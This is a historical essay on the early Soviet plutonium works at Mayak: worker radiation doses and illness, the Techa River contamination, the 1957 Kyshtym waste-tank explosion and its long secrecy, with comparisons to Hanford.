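Soviet scientists had tried the production process only on a small scale. Kurchatov started their first reactor, the experimental F-1, on 25 December 1946. It held about 50 tons of uranium but was cooled only by fans, so scientists could not use it to learn what months of heat, water and intense radiation would do to metal tubes. Chemists had worked out how to separate plutonium using only minute amounts of it. Bochkareva (2020), in *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals*, explains that the program's leaders decided to finish developing these methods in the working plant. She cites a reactor engineer,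 N. S. Burdakov, who wrote that the rush for plutonium left practically no time to complete the research before start-up.

F-1 did provide one clear warning when scientists exposed mice, rats and dogs to its radiation. Kurchatov reported to the country's leaders that every animal had died, some at once and others within weeks or months.

### Emptying the first reactor by hand

The Mayak reactor started on 19 June 1948. Its fuel was short uranium cylinders, called slugs, inside aluminum tubes that ran through a large stack of graphite. Water flowed past the slugs to cool them. The reactor was loaded with all the uranium the program had collected, including slugs that inspectors had rejected as defective.

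Within a day some slugs had fused to the graphite, and the operators had to shut the reactor down and bore them out by hand. The plant's director allowed each person 25 roentgens for the job. All the reactor workers reached that limit before the job was done, so managers asked for volunteers to go in again and then brought in soldiers. For security reasons, they could not use prisoners.

About a month later more slugs fused, and this time the directorate in charge of the program refused to let the plant stop the reactor. Bochkareva recounts that the crew broke radiation safety rules by making repairs while it was running, because a shutdown might have meant missing the deadline.

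The aluminum tubes were a worse problem. They corroded and leaked water into the graphite. Water absorbs neutrons, so wet graphite makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. Late in 1948 another accident contaminated almost every room in the building, and by 20 January 1949 the reactor could no longer run. The crew had to replace the tubes with corrosion-resistant ones, which meant taking out all the fuel.

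The cautious course was to leave the reactor shut until the fuel had lost some of its radioactivity. A common rule of thumb says that when a reactor has run for T days, the radiation from its fuel t days after shutdown is roughly in proportion to

t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)

The Mayak reactor had been in service for about 215 days. By this rule, its fuel would have given off about a seventh as much radiation after 90 days as after one day, so a three-month wait could have cut the crew's doses by a similar factor. The program could hardly throw the fuel away, because the reactor held more than 100 tons of uranium and there was no second load.

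Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials, Boris Vannikov and Avramy Zavenyagin, decided to save the fuel and restart the reactor. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, later ran the Soviet nuclear industry and described the operation in his memoirs, which Kosenko quotes. Crews in the hall above the reactor pulled the fuel up with suction cups and 25-meter rods, removed 39,000 slugs by hand and sorted them for reuse. They also took the graphite apart, dried the bricks and put them back. Slavsky writes that the decision meant overexposing the staff. He says all the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners, but this is hard to reconcile with the security ban of the previous summer.

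Kurchatov helped sort the slugs. One night he sat at a table in the hall, checking them for damage through a magnifying glass. The crew had turned off the audible radiation alarm and made the warning light less sensitive. When the light came on anyway, they found highly radioactive slugs where he was working. Slavsky thought Kurchatov could have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished. His dose is unknown, and nobody reported the radiation levels in different parts of the hall. Among people who picked up slugs, doctors saw some burns so severe that they required amputation.

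The average dose at the reactor in 1949 was 936 millisieverts, or about 94 rem, according to *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008). The limit was 30 rem. Bochkareva reports that a third of the staff received 60 rem that year and a fifth received more than 150.

A three-month wait would probably have delayed the first bomb test from August 1949 to late that year. The Americans did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1954, so the test would still have surprised them, but Soviet leaders could not count on that in January 1949.

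### The radiochemical plant

The radiochemical plant started on 22 December 1948. Its designers knew that the fuel would be dangerous and planned for operators to run the chemistry by remote control, which no Soviet plant had done before. They also required used fuel slugs to be stored for more than 20 days before processing. Kosenko says that the plant sometimes processed slugs sooner because plutonium was needed urgently. Hanford had taken the same shortcut. Slugs processed early were more radioactive, and people at Mayak often had to work beside the equipment.

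In the first runs, the chemists couldn't find the plutonium. Eventually they noticed yellow liquid leaking from the ventilation and realized they had set an air supply too high and blown the whole solution into the ducts. Mistakes like this came from inexperience, since nobody there had run the process at full size. Senior scientists scrubbed the contaminated walls with metal brushes. One of them, Alexandr Ratner, died three years after the start-up. Radioactive solutions also corroded the equipment and leaked, and people had to go in to repair it.

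Soldiers cleaned up many of the spills with rags and buckets. A former worker recalled that they came from the Soviet Union's Asian republics and barely understood Russian. Each went in for 10 to 20 minutes at a time and received 5 roentgens. The plant replaced them after three months, when they had received 45 roentgens, one and a half times the annual limit.

Some of the exposure came from a lack of basic facilities, not from unfamiliar chemistry. The main plants had no canteens and no washrooms where people could change and be checked for contamination after a shift. Workers wore their own clothes and ate at a snack bar in a production building, so they swallowed radioactive material with their food. Leaving out the washrooms was one of the clearest safety shortcuts at Mayak. According to Bochkareva, scientists had recommended them, but managers removed them from the plans, citing pressure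 from above to produce plutonium as fast as possible.

### Plutonium in the lungs

The metallurgical plant was still in makeshift buildings, with ordinary laboratory fume hoods and no showers, when it received its first plutonium concentrate on 26 February 1949. Chemists carried radioactive solutions in glass vessels set in buckets, and they put their heads inside the hoods to see whether the plutonium had settled. One man's laboratory used plywood-covered metal containers as chairs, and he learned only later that the plywood was there because the containers held plutonium concentrate.

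To make the metal, workers heated plutonium compounds in a furnace, broke the lining with a hammer and took out the ingot. This work filled the air with fine radioactive dust. Bochkareva cites an estimate that from 1949 to 1956 the air contained tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much radioactivity as modern rules allow. Workers had no respirators from 1949 to 1958, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. Los Alamos had adopted filter masks in March 1944.

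Doctors eventually found plutonium pneumosclerosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 123 people. They recorded 13 deaths among those whose scarring progressed, but Bochkareva says the real number was much higher. Standring and colleagues report that autopsies of 120 workers from the radiochemical and metallurgical plants found an average of 4.1 kilobecquerels of plutonium per body. That is about 1.8 micrograms, more than three times the American limit of 1950. A few very high values raised the average, and more than half the bodies contained less than 1.5 kilobecquerels.

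The pressure to meet production targets may also have contributed to a criticality accident. On 15 March 1953 Alexandr Karatygin, a shift supervisor at the radiochemical plant, combined plutonium solutions in a container that already held five liters of unrecorded solution, and the mixture started a chain reaction. He received about 1,000 roentgens, mostly to his legs, and doctors had to amputate both. He lived another 35 years. Kosenko cites an official's explanation that middle managers kept secret reserves of plutonium in case they fell short of the plan, which may be why the solution was missing from the records.

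### Official limits and recorded doses

Kosenko, under the spelling Kossenko, had earlier led the study *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994). Its foreword gives the official limits for workers. A committee set the first one in 1946, at 60 rem a year. In 1948 the limit became 0.1 rem a day or 30 rem a year, essentially the American tolerance dose. After an accident, a worker could receive 25 rem in 15 minutes or 100 rem in a year. In 1953 the ordinary limit fell to 15 rem a year. Bochkareva dates the approval of the 1948 limits to August, two months after the reactor started.

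Kosenko's later account puts the first limit at 15 roentgens a year. The figure of 30 is more likely, because Bochkareva also gives it and uses it to count the workers who exceeded the limit.

The table sets the limits beside average external doses. A dash marks a year for which these sources give no average.

| Year | Limit (rem) | Reactor (rem) | Radiochemical plant (rem) | All three plants (rad) |
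|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 60, then 30 from August | — | Opened 22 December | about 20 or more |
| 1949 | 30 | 94 | more than 70 | about 20 or more |
| 1950 | 30 | — | 140 | about 20 or more |
| 1951 | 30 | — | 190 | 25 |
| 1952 | 30 | — | more than 70 | about 20 or more |
| 1953 | 15 | — | more than 70 | about 20 or more |

Bochkareva's 1950 and 1951 averages for the radiochemical plant cover 600 workers whom doctors were monitoring. She also reports that 85 percent of the plant's staff exceeded the limit in those years. The other averages for the two separate plants come from Standring and colleagues. At the metallurgical plant, more than 30 percent of the staff averaged over 90 rem a year, and some received 300.

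The last column comes from *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, except for the 1951 figure. That figure comes from *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* by Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada (2026), who used modern dose reconstructions.

These figures don't fit together well. Radiochemical workers made up 41 percent of the group in *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers*. If they made up the same share of the workforce in 1951 and averaged just 70 rem, their doses alone would have brought the average for all workers to about 29. The modern figure of 25 is for the liver, which other tissue partly shields, and that may explain some of the difference. The 600 workers may also have received unusually high doses. All the figures show that doses were very high, but the true average for any one year is uncertain.

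At least one published figure must be wrong. Kosenko quotes a dose rate of 180 roentgens an hour in the radiochemical plant's control rooms during routine operation. That would have killed the operators after a few hours, so someone probably copied or translated the unit incorrectly.

Radiation levels at the reactor help explain why its staff exceeded their limit. A plant doctor, V. N. Doshchenko, put the radiation in the reactor's central hall at 2,500 times the natural background. If the background was 10 to 20 millionths of a roentgen an hour, someone standing there would have received a day's allowance in two to four hours. The level was tens of times higher where people were making repairs.

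Some dose records were also false. Glen Reeves, an American physician who wrote the foreword to the 1994 study, spoke to scientists who had sometimes left their dosimeters at home when they expected a high dose. He also heard of "administrative" doses, where someone replaced a higher reading with a figure at or just below the limit. Burdakov could not recall anyone at the reactor refusing to work in high radiation, and said managers had to hold people back. That may be true of committed engineers, but prisoners and conscripts had much less freedom to refuse.

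### Recognizing chronic radiation sickness

Doctors had to diagnose workers without the dose records. Officials kept medical staff out of the main workplaces until late 1952 and kept the film-badge readings secret until about 1954. Angelina Guskova, who treated workers from 1949, recalled that supervisors sent people to her ward after emergency work, often the same evening, and told her only by word of mouth that these patients might have been overexposed.

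The doctors used blood tests to get some of the information that the records would have provided. Heavy radiation exposure keeps the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, so a worker's blood counts fall over the following weeks and months. The doctors registered the first cases of long-term illness in early 1949. Patients slept badly, lost their appetite, became irritable and had trouble concentrating or remembering. Strain and overwork could have caused all of these symptoms, but were less likely to cause low counts of every kind of blood cell.

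Guskova, her colleague G. D. Baysogolov and their team named the condition chronic radiation sickness. It does not appear in the international list of diseases. Kossenko and colleagues think this is because no other population had received such large doses over such long periods.

Patients' symptoms improved and their blood counts returned to normal only after their exposure to radiation stopped, so the main treatment was to move them away from it. Plant operators who fell ill could transfer to light work in a clean area at their average pay, with two months of hospital treatment and a stay at a resort. Vladimir Chervinsky, who did construction work at the plant as a teenager, described these benefits in a 2004 letter to a newspaper. He wrote that contract workers like him received none of them.

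For some workers the move came too late. After three months at the radiochemical plant, Alexandr Aliev had a platelet count of 163,000, below the normal minimum of 200,000. After six months it was 46,000, and he had received 668 roentgens. He left the plant as an invalid and was fairly well for the next 20 months, but he died 33 months after starting work there. His doctor diagnosed acute leukemia.

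Doctors outside Guskova's ward could miss radiation sickness. A group of men who had dug a trench in contaminated ground became nauseated, and doctors treated them for food poisoning. A few days later the men went back to the same trench. No one suspected radiation sickness until after that, when their skin and blood changed.

At the radiochemical plant in 1950 and 1951, 451 of 1,119 workers had blood abnormalities and 131 were hospitalized. Bochkareva reports that by 1958 doctors had diagnosed radiation injuries in more than 2,000 people there. Kossenko and colleagues count several hundred Mayak workers with chronic radiation sickness, which is a narrower diagnosis.

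### What happened to the workers later

In the 1980s Russian researchers began assembling a register of everyone who had worked in the main plants, and the United States later helped pay for the research. *Cardiovascular Diseases in the Cohort of Workers First Employed at Mayak PA* (Azizova, Muirhead and colleagues, 2010) covered 12,210 people hired between 1948 and 1958. Their total gamma doses averaged 0.91 gray (91 rad) for men and 0.65 gray (65 rad) for women. Only 30 percent had ever been measured for plutonium in their bodies. Average external doses at Mayak were higher than those of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, though the Mayak workers received theirs over years.

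The clearest harm is in the organs where plutonium collects. *Lung Cancer Mortality among Male Nuclear Workers of the Mayak Facilities* (2000) compared 1,669 men from the radiochemical and metallurgical plants with 2,172 reactor workers, who had been exposed only to gamma rays. This helped to separate the effects of gamma rays from those of the alpha radiation emitted by plutonium. Deaths from lung cancer rose with the dose of each.

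*Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, published in 2024, summarizes earlier studies of liver cancer. Among workers hired by 1958, 60 had died of the disease by 1996, and the risk was higher in people with more than 7.4 kilobecquerels of plutonium. Ten of the deaths were from angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and eight of those were women. A later study estimated that each gray of alpha radiation to the liver raised the death rate from liver cancer by 260 percent in men and 2,900 percent in women. These estimates are rough because the study had plutonium doses for only 26 of the 75 people who had died, and the range for women is 980 to 9,500 percent. Liver cancer is normally rarer in women, which may explain part of the difference between the sexes.

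The evidence on heart disease is weaker. The 2010 study found that new cases of ischemic heart disease, caused by poor blood supply to the heart, became more common as the gamma dose rose, but the increase in deaths was not statistically significant. *Ionizing radiation, cerebrovascular disease, and consequent dementia*, a review, describes the same pattern for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. New cases rose by 46 percent per gray, but deaths did not rise significantly. Doctors may have examined the most exposed workers more often and so found more mild disease in them, although radiation could also cause disease that seldom kills.

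In the newest analysis, Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada followed 22,377 people hired between 1948 and 1982, some of them until 2018. By then 14,362 had died, 6,019 of them from diseases of the heart and blood vessels. The estimated risk of such a death rose 3 percent per gray of gamma radiation, but the range ran from a 2 percent fall to an 8 percent rise, so the data are consistent with no effect.

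The three researchers then split each person's dose between years of heavy exposure and years of lighter exposure. When they drew the line at 25 milligrays a year or higher, the dose from the heavier years carried a small but statistically significant risk of about 5 or 6 percent per gray. But with the line at 5 milligrays a year, radiation below it appeared to cut the risk by 425 percent per gray. By that estimate, someone who built up 0.1 gray at that rate, which would take at least 20 years, would be about 42 percent less likely to die of these diseases. Radiation is very unlikely to protect people that well. Healthy people stay in a job longer and so collect more years of low exposure, which probably explains much of the effect. The same kind of bias could distort the risk estimate for higher dose rates.

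### Reconstructing the doses

Specialists calculate gamma doses by converting each year's film badge reading into a dose to each organ. Plutonium doses require more guesswork. As at Los Alamos, specialists work back from a urine test to the amount a worker took in, here with a model of how plutonium moves through the body. The model then predicts how much reached the liver, bones and other organs each year. *The Mayak Worker Dosimetry System (MWDS-2013)* (Napier, 2017) introduces the version of the system that the newest heart study used.

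In the 2026 study, laboratories had made such measurements for only 44.8 percent of the workers who may have inhaled plutonium. The share was 72.2 percent among those who had never moved away from the plant's city, so people who left early were much less likely to have been tested. Workers who died early may also have been missed. Illness may also change how much plutonium a person excretes. *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* covers this subject.

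If the dose model assumes that plutonium dust dissolves in the lungs faster than it really does, the calculated doses will be wrong in the same direction for many workers, and a larger study will not average out the error. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* accounts for this kind of error by using many simulated versions of the dose records to give a more realistic range for the risk.

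The register covers people hired at the plants, so it leaves out the prisoners and soldiers who built them and cleaned up the spills. The 2026 study also excluded 43 workers who had suffered acute radiation sickness. These omissions are the biggest gap in the evidence, and because of them the study can't show all the harm that making the first Soviet plutonium did to people.

### Money, secrecy and the deadline

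The historian Kate Brown argues that Mayak's leaders, working on a "shoe-string budget" and rushing to end the American nuclear monopoly, saved money by cutting corners on training, buildings, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Security officials made workers memorize complicated blueprints and did not tell them about the dangers of the materials they handled. Bochkareva instead attributes most mistakes to the novelty of the work, not negligence, and writes that the leadership wanted plutonium as soon as possible, whatever it cost.

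Good evidence suggests that the project was not generally short of money. Stalin had told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods, and in 1947 he assigned the project gold and platinum, which the chemists used for corrosion-resistant vessels. Builders also had to make the walls of one laboratory as smooth as those of Moscow's old merchant houses, so that workers could wash every particle off them. But the same plant had no showers. The managers who cut the washrooms said they did it for speed, although a manager short of builders and materials might not have distinguished a lack of time from a lack of money. Brown is right that they cut corners on buildings and protection, but the deadline explains the decisions with a recorded reason better than a shortage of money does.

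Ignorance explains the blocked reactor tubes, the lost plutonium solution and perhaps the failure to foresee how much damage inhaled plutonium would do, but not repairing a running reactor against the rules or keeping people at work while they received doses far above a limit the government had approved in August 1948.

Secrecy also kept people from learning what others already knew. About 40 kilometers from the reactor, the government had set up Laboratory B, where Soviet scientists, some of them prisoners, worked with Germans on the effects of radiation. One researcher, Vera Streltsova, had orders to kill her rats within 30 days of injecting them with radioactive material. She let one group live, and several of them developed cancers of the bones, liver and lungs. The laboratory typed three copies of each secret report. One went to an institute in the same secret system, but other specialists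 never saw the reports. Brown's emphasis on secrecy is therefore well supported, including by Bochkareva's own evidence about the doctors.

Brown also calls the result a catastrophe deadlier than an attack like the one on Hiroshima. The worker studies can't support that claim, because at least 70,000 people died at Hiroshima, about five times the number of deaths from all causes in the 2026 study. The claim would have to rest mainly on deaths among people outside the register, including those living near the plant.

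Doses at Mayak fell by more than half in 1953 and 1954, and by about 1960 they were mostly within the limits. Bochkareva says that later Soviet nuclear plants used Mayak's experience and avoided overexposing their staff, though she gives no dose figures for them. If she is right, a secret plant under the same government could protect its workers once its equipment had been tested and its staff knew how to use it.

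## Waste put off until later: the Techa River and the Kyshtym explosion

A bomb program needs a reactor and chemists, but it can start without a plan for the liquid waste from reprocessing. Managers at Mayak poured this waste into the Techa River from 1949 and into a small lake from 1951. In 1953 they began storing it in steel tanks, one of which exploded in 1957.

### The Techa River

The Techa is a small river that flows past the Mayak plant. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, put the radioactivity that Mayak discharged into the river at more than 100 million billion becquerels, or about 2.7 million curies. Mayak released about 98 percent of this between December 1949 and November 1951, an average of about 3,600 curies a day. The river received about as much radioactivity every two or three days as Hanford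 released in the Green Run. About a quarter of the radioactivity discharged came from strontium-90 and cesium-137, which take around 30 years to lose half their radioactivity.

Akleyev (2020) notes that some of the discharges were planned and others accidental. *Review of historical monitoring data on Techa River contamination* attributes them to the rapid growth of plutonium production and the lack of reliable waste technology. The lack of technology explains only part of it, because Hanford had kept its most radioactive waste in buried steel and concrete tanks since it began separating plutonium in 1944. The first 64 tanks were built at the same time as the plant. Soviet builders could have done the same from 1946 without delaying the first plutonium if they had been given the steel, concrete and labor, but using the river left those for work that had a deadline.

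About 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the first 237 kilometers of the river below the plant in 1949, according to Cochran and colleagues. Many villagers drank from the river because there were few wells and the well water tasted worse. They also fished and washed in it, and used it to water their gardens and cattle. Floods spread contaminated mud over the banks and pastures, and nobody warned the villagers about the contamination.

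The authorities surveyed the river in the summer of 1951. At Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 kilometers below the outfall, radiation at spots on the bank measured 5 roentgens an hour, while levels on the roads were close to natural background. Someone washing clothes at one of those spots would have reached a Mayak worker's annual dose limit in six hours.

Officials banned the use of river water in Metlino that August. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the other riverside villages didn't get new wells until 1953 and 1954. By then people had taken in most of the strontium they would ever get from the river. Between 1953 and 1961 the authorities moved about 7,500 people away, but they didn't move Metlino until 1956. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 3.6 rem to 140 rem, with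 the highest in Metlino. Muslyumovo, 78 kilometers downstream, was outside the evacuated stretch.

A well costs very little compared with a plutonium plant, and digging one does not reduce plutonium production. Warning people would have cost even less, but it would have meant telling them about the plant upstream.

### Cancer in the river villages

The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years. Shishkina and her colleagues reconstructed doses for 48,036 people who lived along the river or in the area that the 1957 explosion contaminated. They put the average marrow dose at 0.21 gray (21 rad), compared with 0.03 gray for the stomach. These estimates are rough, and any one person's true marrow dose could easily be a third of the estimate or three times as high.

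Leukemia is the clearest sign of harm, as expected of a cancer that begins in the marrow. *Leukaemia incidence in the Techa River Cohort* followed 28,223 villagers from 1953 to 2007 and attributed almost half of 72 leukemia cases to radiation, a count that excludes one type radiation does not seem to cause. The effect is much smaller for cancers of solid organs. *Solid cancer mortality in the techa river cohort (1950-2007)* (2013) attributed about 50 of 2,303 deaths (2 percent) to radiation from the river.

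The leukemia study used newer dose estimates, which cut the estimated risk per unit of dose to about half the earlier figure. This does not mean radiation caused half as many cases, because doubling everyone's estimated dose would halve the risk per unit of dose but leave the number of cases attributed to radiation about the same.

In *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015) found a clear link with dose for only two individual cancers, those of the esophagus and uterus. When they left out esophageal cancer, the overall link between dose and solid cancer weakened but remained.

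The largest analysis covers 47,950 people, combining the river villagers with people from the area contaminated in 1957. Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, reports 3,783 deaths from solid cancers among them and estimates that the risk rises by 6 percent for every 100 milligrays, with a range of about 2 to 11 percent. At their average dose of 37 milligrays, radiation would have caused roughly 80 of the deaths. About 1,600 people belong to both groups, and their doses averaged 271 milligrays.

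Researchers lost track of 7,369 people in the combined group, and another 8,509 moved out of the study area. The prospects for further work also worsened when the United States ended almost thirty years of funding after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which left the scientists to finish and publish the remaining analyses (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*).

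### From the river to a lake

In September 1951, after the survey, the plant diverted its waste from the river to Lake Karachay, a 45-hectare lake 2 to 3 meters deep with no surface outlet. This kept the waste away from the villages but left it in the open. Highly radioactive waste probably went into the lake for more than a year, because the storage tanks weren't ready until 1953. Waste with lower radioactivity went there for decades afterward.

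By 1990 the lake held about 98 million curies of cesium-137, roughly 40 times as much as the Chernobyl accident released. Radiation near the outfall reached 600 roentgens an hour, enough to give a person a lethal dose in an hour. Radioactive water had also seeped 2.5 to 3 kilometers through the ground.

In the spring of 1967, after a dry winter had shrunk the lake, wind blew dust from the exposed bed over at least 1,800 square kilometers, where 41,500 people lived. The dust contained about 600 curies of cesium and strontium. Standring and his colleagues put the average external dose for the 4,800 people closest to the lake at 13 millisieverts, or 1.3 rem. That is a small dose, but some of these villages had already received fallout from the 1957 explosion. Workers then began filling in the lake, later using hollow concrete blocks, rock and soil, and did not finish covering it until 2015.

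### How the tank came to explode

The new storage was a great improvement on a lake. Builders lined an underground concrete trench with stainless steel and installed the tanks at a depth of 8.2 meters. Cochran and colleagues describe a design for 20 tanks, although other accounts say there were 16. The waste heated itself as it decayed, so water flowed around each tank to cool it. The operators left fresh waste there for a year and then treated it again to recover more plutonium and uranium. The waste was therefore still useful for production, which may help explain why it was kept in proper tanks.

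Some of the instruments that monitored the tanks failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to repair them. As the waste evaporated, the tanks became lighter and floated upward in the cooling water, which broke the seals on their pipes. Waste leaked into the cooling water, which the plant then had to treat as well. It lacked the capacity to treat so much water, so the operators cooled the tanks only some of the time.

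The cooling then failed completely in a tank without working instruments. The water boiled away and left a crust of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate from the chemical process. Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so a dry mixture of the two is explosive. The crust reached about 350 °C and exploded at 4:20 p.m. on 29 September 1957.

*The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) says that the broken cooling system had gone unrepaired for a considerable time. Some popular accounts date the failure to 1956, while Cochran and colleagues give no date. A rough estimate of how long the tank took to dry out gives a minimum for how long the cooling system had been broken.

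The tank held about 20 million curies, which is 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays a second. Most of them came from cerium-144 and the element it decays into. An average decay in this mixture releases about 0.7 MeV, and 1 MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so the waste produced

7.4 × 10¹⁷ × 0.7 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 83,000 watts

or about as much heat as 40 electric kettles. The amount of liquid is less certain. Cochran and colleagues report 70 to 80 tonnes of waste, but also a tank volume of 300 cubic meters, which would hold more than 300 tonnes. The smaller figure may be the weight of what was left after a fuller tank had dried. The table gives estimates for both, using the salt content they report for the plant's waste. It assumes that the liquid started at 30 °C, that its heat output stayed constant and that no heat escaped through the walls.

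| Stage (estimated time) | 75 tonnes of liquid | 300 cubic meters of liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Warming to 100 °C | 3 days | 13 days |
| Boiling off the water | 20 days | 87 days |
| Heating the dry salts to 350 °C | half a day | 2 to 3 days |
| Total | about 3 weeks | about 15 weeks |

A real tank would lose some heat to its surroundings and take longer, although the waste was somewhat hotter in the preceding months. Even by the shortest estimate, the operators had about three weeks to notice. Reading a thermometer once a week would probably have been enough. Replacing the water as it boiled off would have taken about two liters a minute, much less than a garden hose delivers.

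Naseer puts the explosion at 70 to 100 tons of TNT, as do Cochran and colleagues. The chemistry suggests a smaller one. A tonne of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate, mixed in ideal proportions, releases about as much energy as 0.7 tonnes of TNT, so even 80 tonnes would equal only about 57 tonnes of TNT. Naseer says the salt was ammonium nitrate, but the process he describes used sodium compounds, and ammonium nitrate would release only slightly more energy. Either the published figure is too high or the tank held more than 80 tonnes.

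The explosion threw the tank's meter-thick concrete lid 25 meters and damaged two neighboring tanks. Naseer puts the lid's weight at 160 tonnes and says the blast destroyed a brick wall 200 meters away.

### The cloud and the evacuations

About 90 percent of the radioactive material fell close to the tank. The other 2 million curies rose about a kilometer and drifted north-northeast, reaching the Kamensk-Uralsky area in four hours and Tyumen in eleven. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on Soviet maps, because the plant's own city was secret.

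The cloud contaminated a strip about 300 kilometers long, now known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace. About 270,000 people lived in the 217 towns and villages where strontium-90 exceeded 0.1 curie per square kilometer, roughly twice the level from worldwide bomb tests. Most of them received little radiation. Guards at the plant received the largest reported dose, about 100 roentgens. Workers carried contamination into their city on their shoes and on bus wheels.

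Officials approved an emergency plan on 2 October. They evacuated about 1,100 people from Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva, the three villages nearest the plant, 7 to 10 days after the explosion, or up to 14 by Naseer's account. The authorities slaughtered the villagers' livestock and destroyed their homes. By one calculation, someone who stayed in those villages for a month would have received 150 to 300 rads. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives external doses of 65 to 130 rads (650 to 1,300 milligrays) for people in the places evacuated within ten days. The evacuation therefore probably prevented more than half of the first month's dose, and leaving on the second day would have prevented most of the rest.

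Other villages waited much longer to be evacuated. The authorities eventually decided that nobody should live where strontium exceeded 2 curies per square kilometer. They began a second round of evacuations about eight months after the explosion and moved the last villagers nearly two years after it, bringing the total to more than 10,000 people. Naseer says officials gave no reason for the evacuations. Police guarded the closed zone, but villagers kept grazing animals and cutting hay there because they lacked clean pasture and nobody had told them about the contamination.

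Food was a particular problem because the cloud arrived during the 1957 harvest, when much of the grain was lying in the open, and people ate that harvest. Inspectors had no official limits for radioactivity in food until May 1958, and in the first two years they removed only 2 or 3 percent of the local supply. The region's only laboratory that could test food for radioactivity belonged to Mayak.

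Doctors found no acute radiation sickness among the villagers they examined. Blood counts fell on average and then recovered over the next year or two. Among 21,427 people from the contaminated area, 1,039 had died of solid cancers by the end of 2006, and radiation probably accounts for about 26 of those deaths. That estimate depends heavily on the few people with the highest doses, and the true number could be close to zero or more than twice as high. The damage to the forest was much easier to see, with every pine in the worst-affected 20 square kilometers dead by the autumn of 1959.

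### Thirty-two years of secrecy

Vague reports of an accident reached Western newspapers in 1958, but few people noticed. In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. He had assumed that Western experts already knew, but Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story rubbish. Within weeks Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote that he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen empty countryside and road signs telling drivers not to stop.

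Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published studies of how strontium moved through lakes, soil, plants and animals, without saying where they worked or how the strontium had got there. The contaminated areas were far too large for a deliberate experiment, and the species in them pointed to the Urals. He set out the case in *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979).

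Researchers at two American laboratories read the same journals and reached different conclusions. At Oak Ridge, John Trabalka and two colleagues concluded in 1979 that there had been a serious accident, most likely a chemical explosion in stored waste. They noticed that about 30 small communities had disappeared from Soviet maps. The contamination also contained a lot of strontium and little cesium, which suggested waste from a chemical plant, because a bomb test produces both. Diane Soran and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos argued in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982) that years of careless waste handling explained the evidence better than one large explosion.

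Oak Ridge was right about the explosion, and Los Alamos was right that the plant had contaminated its surroundings for years. Medvedev was right about the waste, but the medical studies do not support his claim of hundreds of deaths. Hill's certainty is the hardest to excuse, because he had no evidence that the explosion hadn't happened and his own organization had tanks full of similar waste.

The CIA already had informants' reports that waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated a large area. It released them in 1977, in censored files, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency also had a strong interest in the site, which was on the planned route of the U-2 spy plane that the Soviets shot down in May 1960. Critics suspected that American officials had kept quiet to avoid alarming people who lived near American nuclear plants. That is possible, but the files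 don't prove it, and intelligence agencies routinely keep such reports secret to protect their informants.

Soviet officials gave details of the accident in 1989. Cochran and colleagues mention that an American delegation visited the site the following June. One member, Donald Wodrich, worked for the company that ran Hanford, and in October 1990 he briefed a federal safety committee on the explosion.

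Other countries could have used this information much sooner. They also kept self-heating waste in tanks, often with nitrates in it, and the accident at Mayak had shown that such waste could explode if it dried out while mixed with something that could burn. In the 1950s, Hanford's operators added ferrocyanide, which can burn, to some of their tanks to remove cesium from the liquid and make room for more waste. The United States government did not treat a possible explosion in those tanks as an urgent problem until around 1990. Later studies found the danger smaller than feared, but for more than thirty years the operators had no chance to check their tanks against the Soviet accident. British officials also could not draw on the Soviet experience of contaminated food when a reactor caught fire at Windscale eleven days after the explosion.

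### Hanford's tanks

Hanford's wartime tanks were stopgap concrete shells, each with a single liner of ordinary carbon steel because stainless steel was scarce. The acidic waste would have eaten through the liner, so operators neutralized it with lye. That increased the waste's volume and left thick sludge at the bottom of the tanks, which is now one of the hardest parts to remove. Engineers expected the tanks to last for decades at most, and presumably expected a better solution by then.

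Instead, the Atomic Energy Commission kept building single-shell tanks until 1964, when there were 149. Some began to leak in the 1950s. The Department of Energy now assumes that 67 have leaked, losing about a million gallons into the ground. The government later built 28 double-shell tanks and pumped most of the free liquid from the old tanks into them. The double-shell tanks are aging too, and one has already leaked into the space between its shells.

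Hanford still stores about 56 million gallons of waste in tanks, enough to fill more than 80 Olympic swimming pools. In October 2025, a new plant there began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass, nearly 81 years after the site first separated plutonium. Officials estimate that finishing the cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

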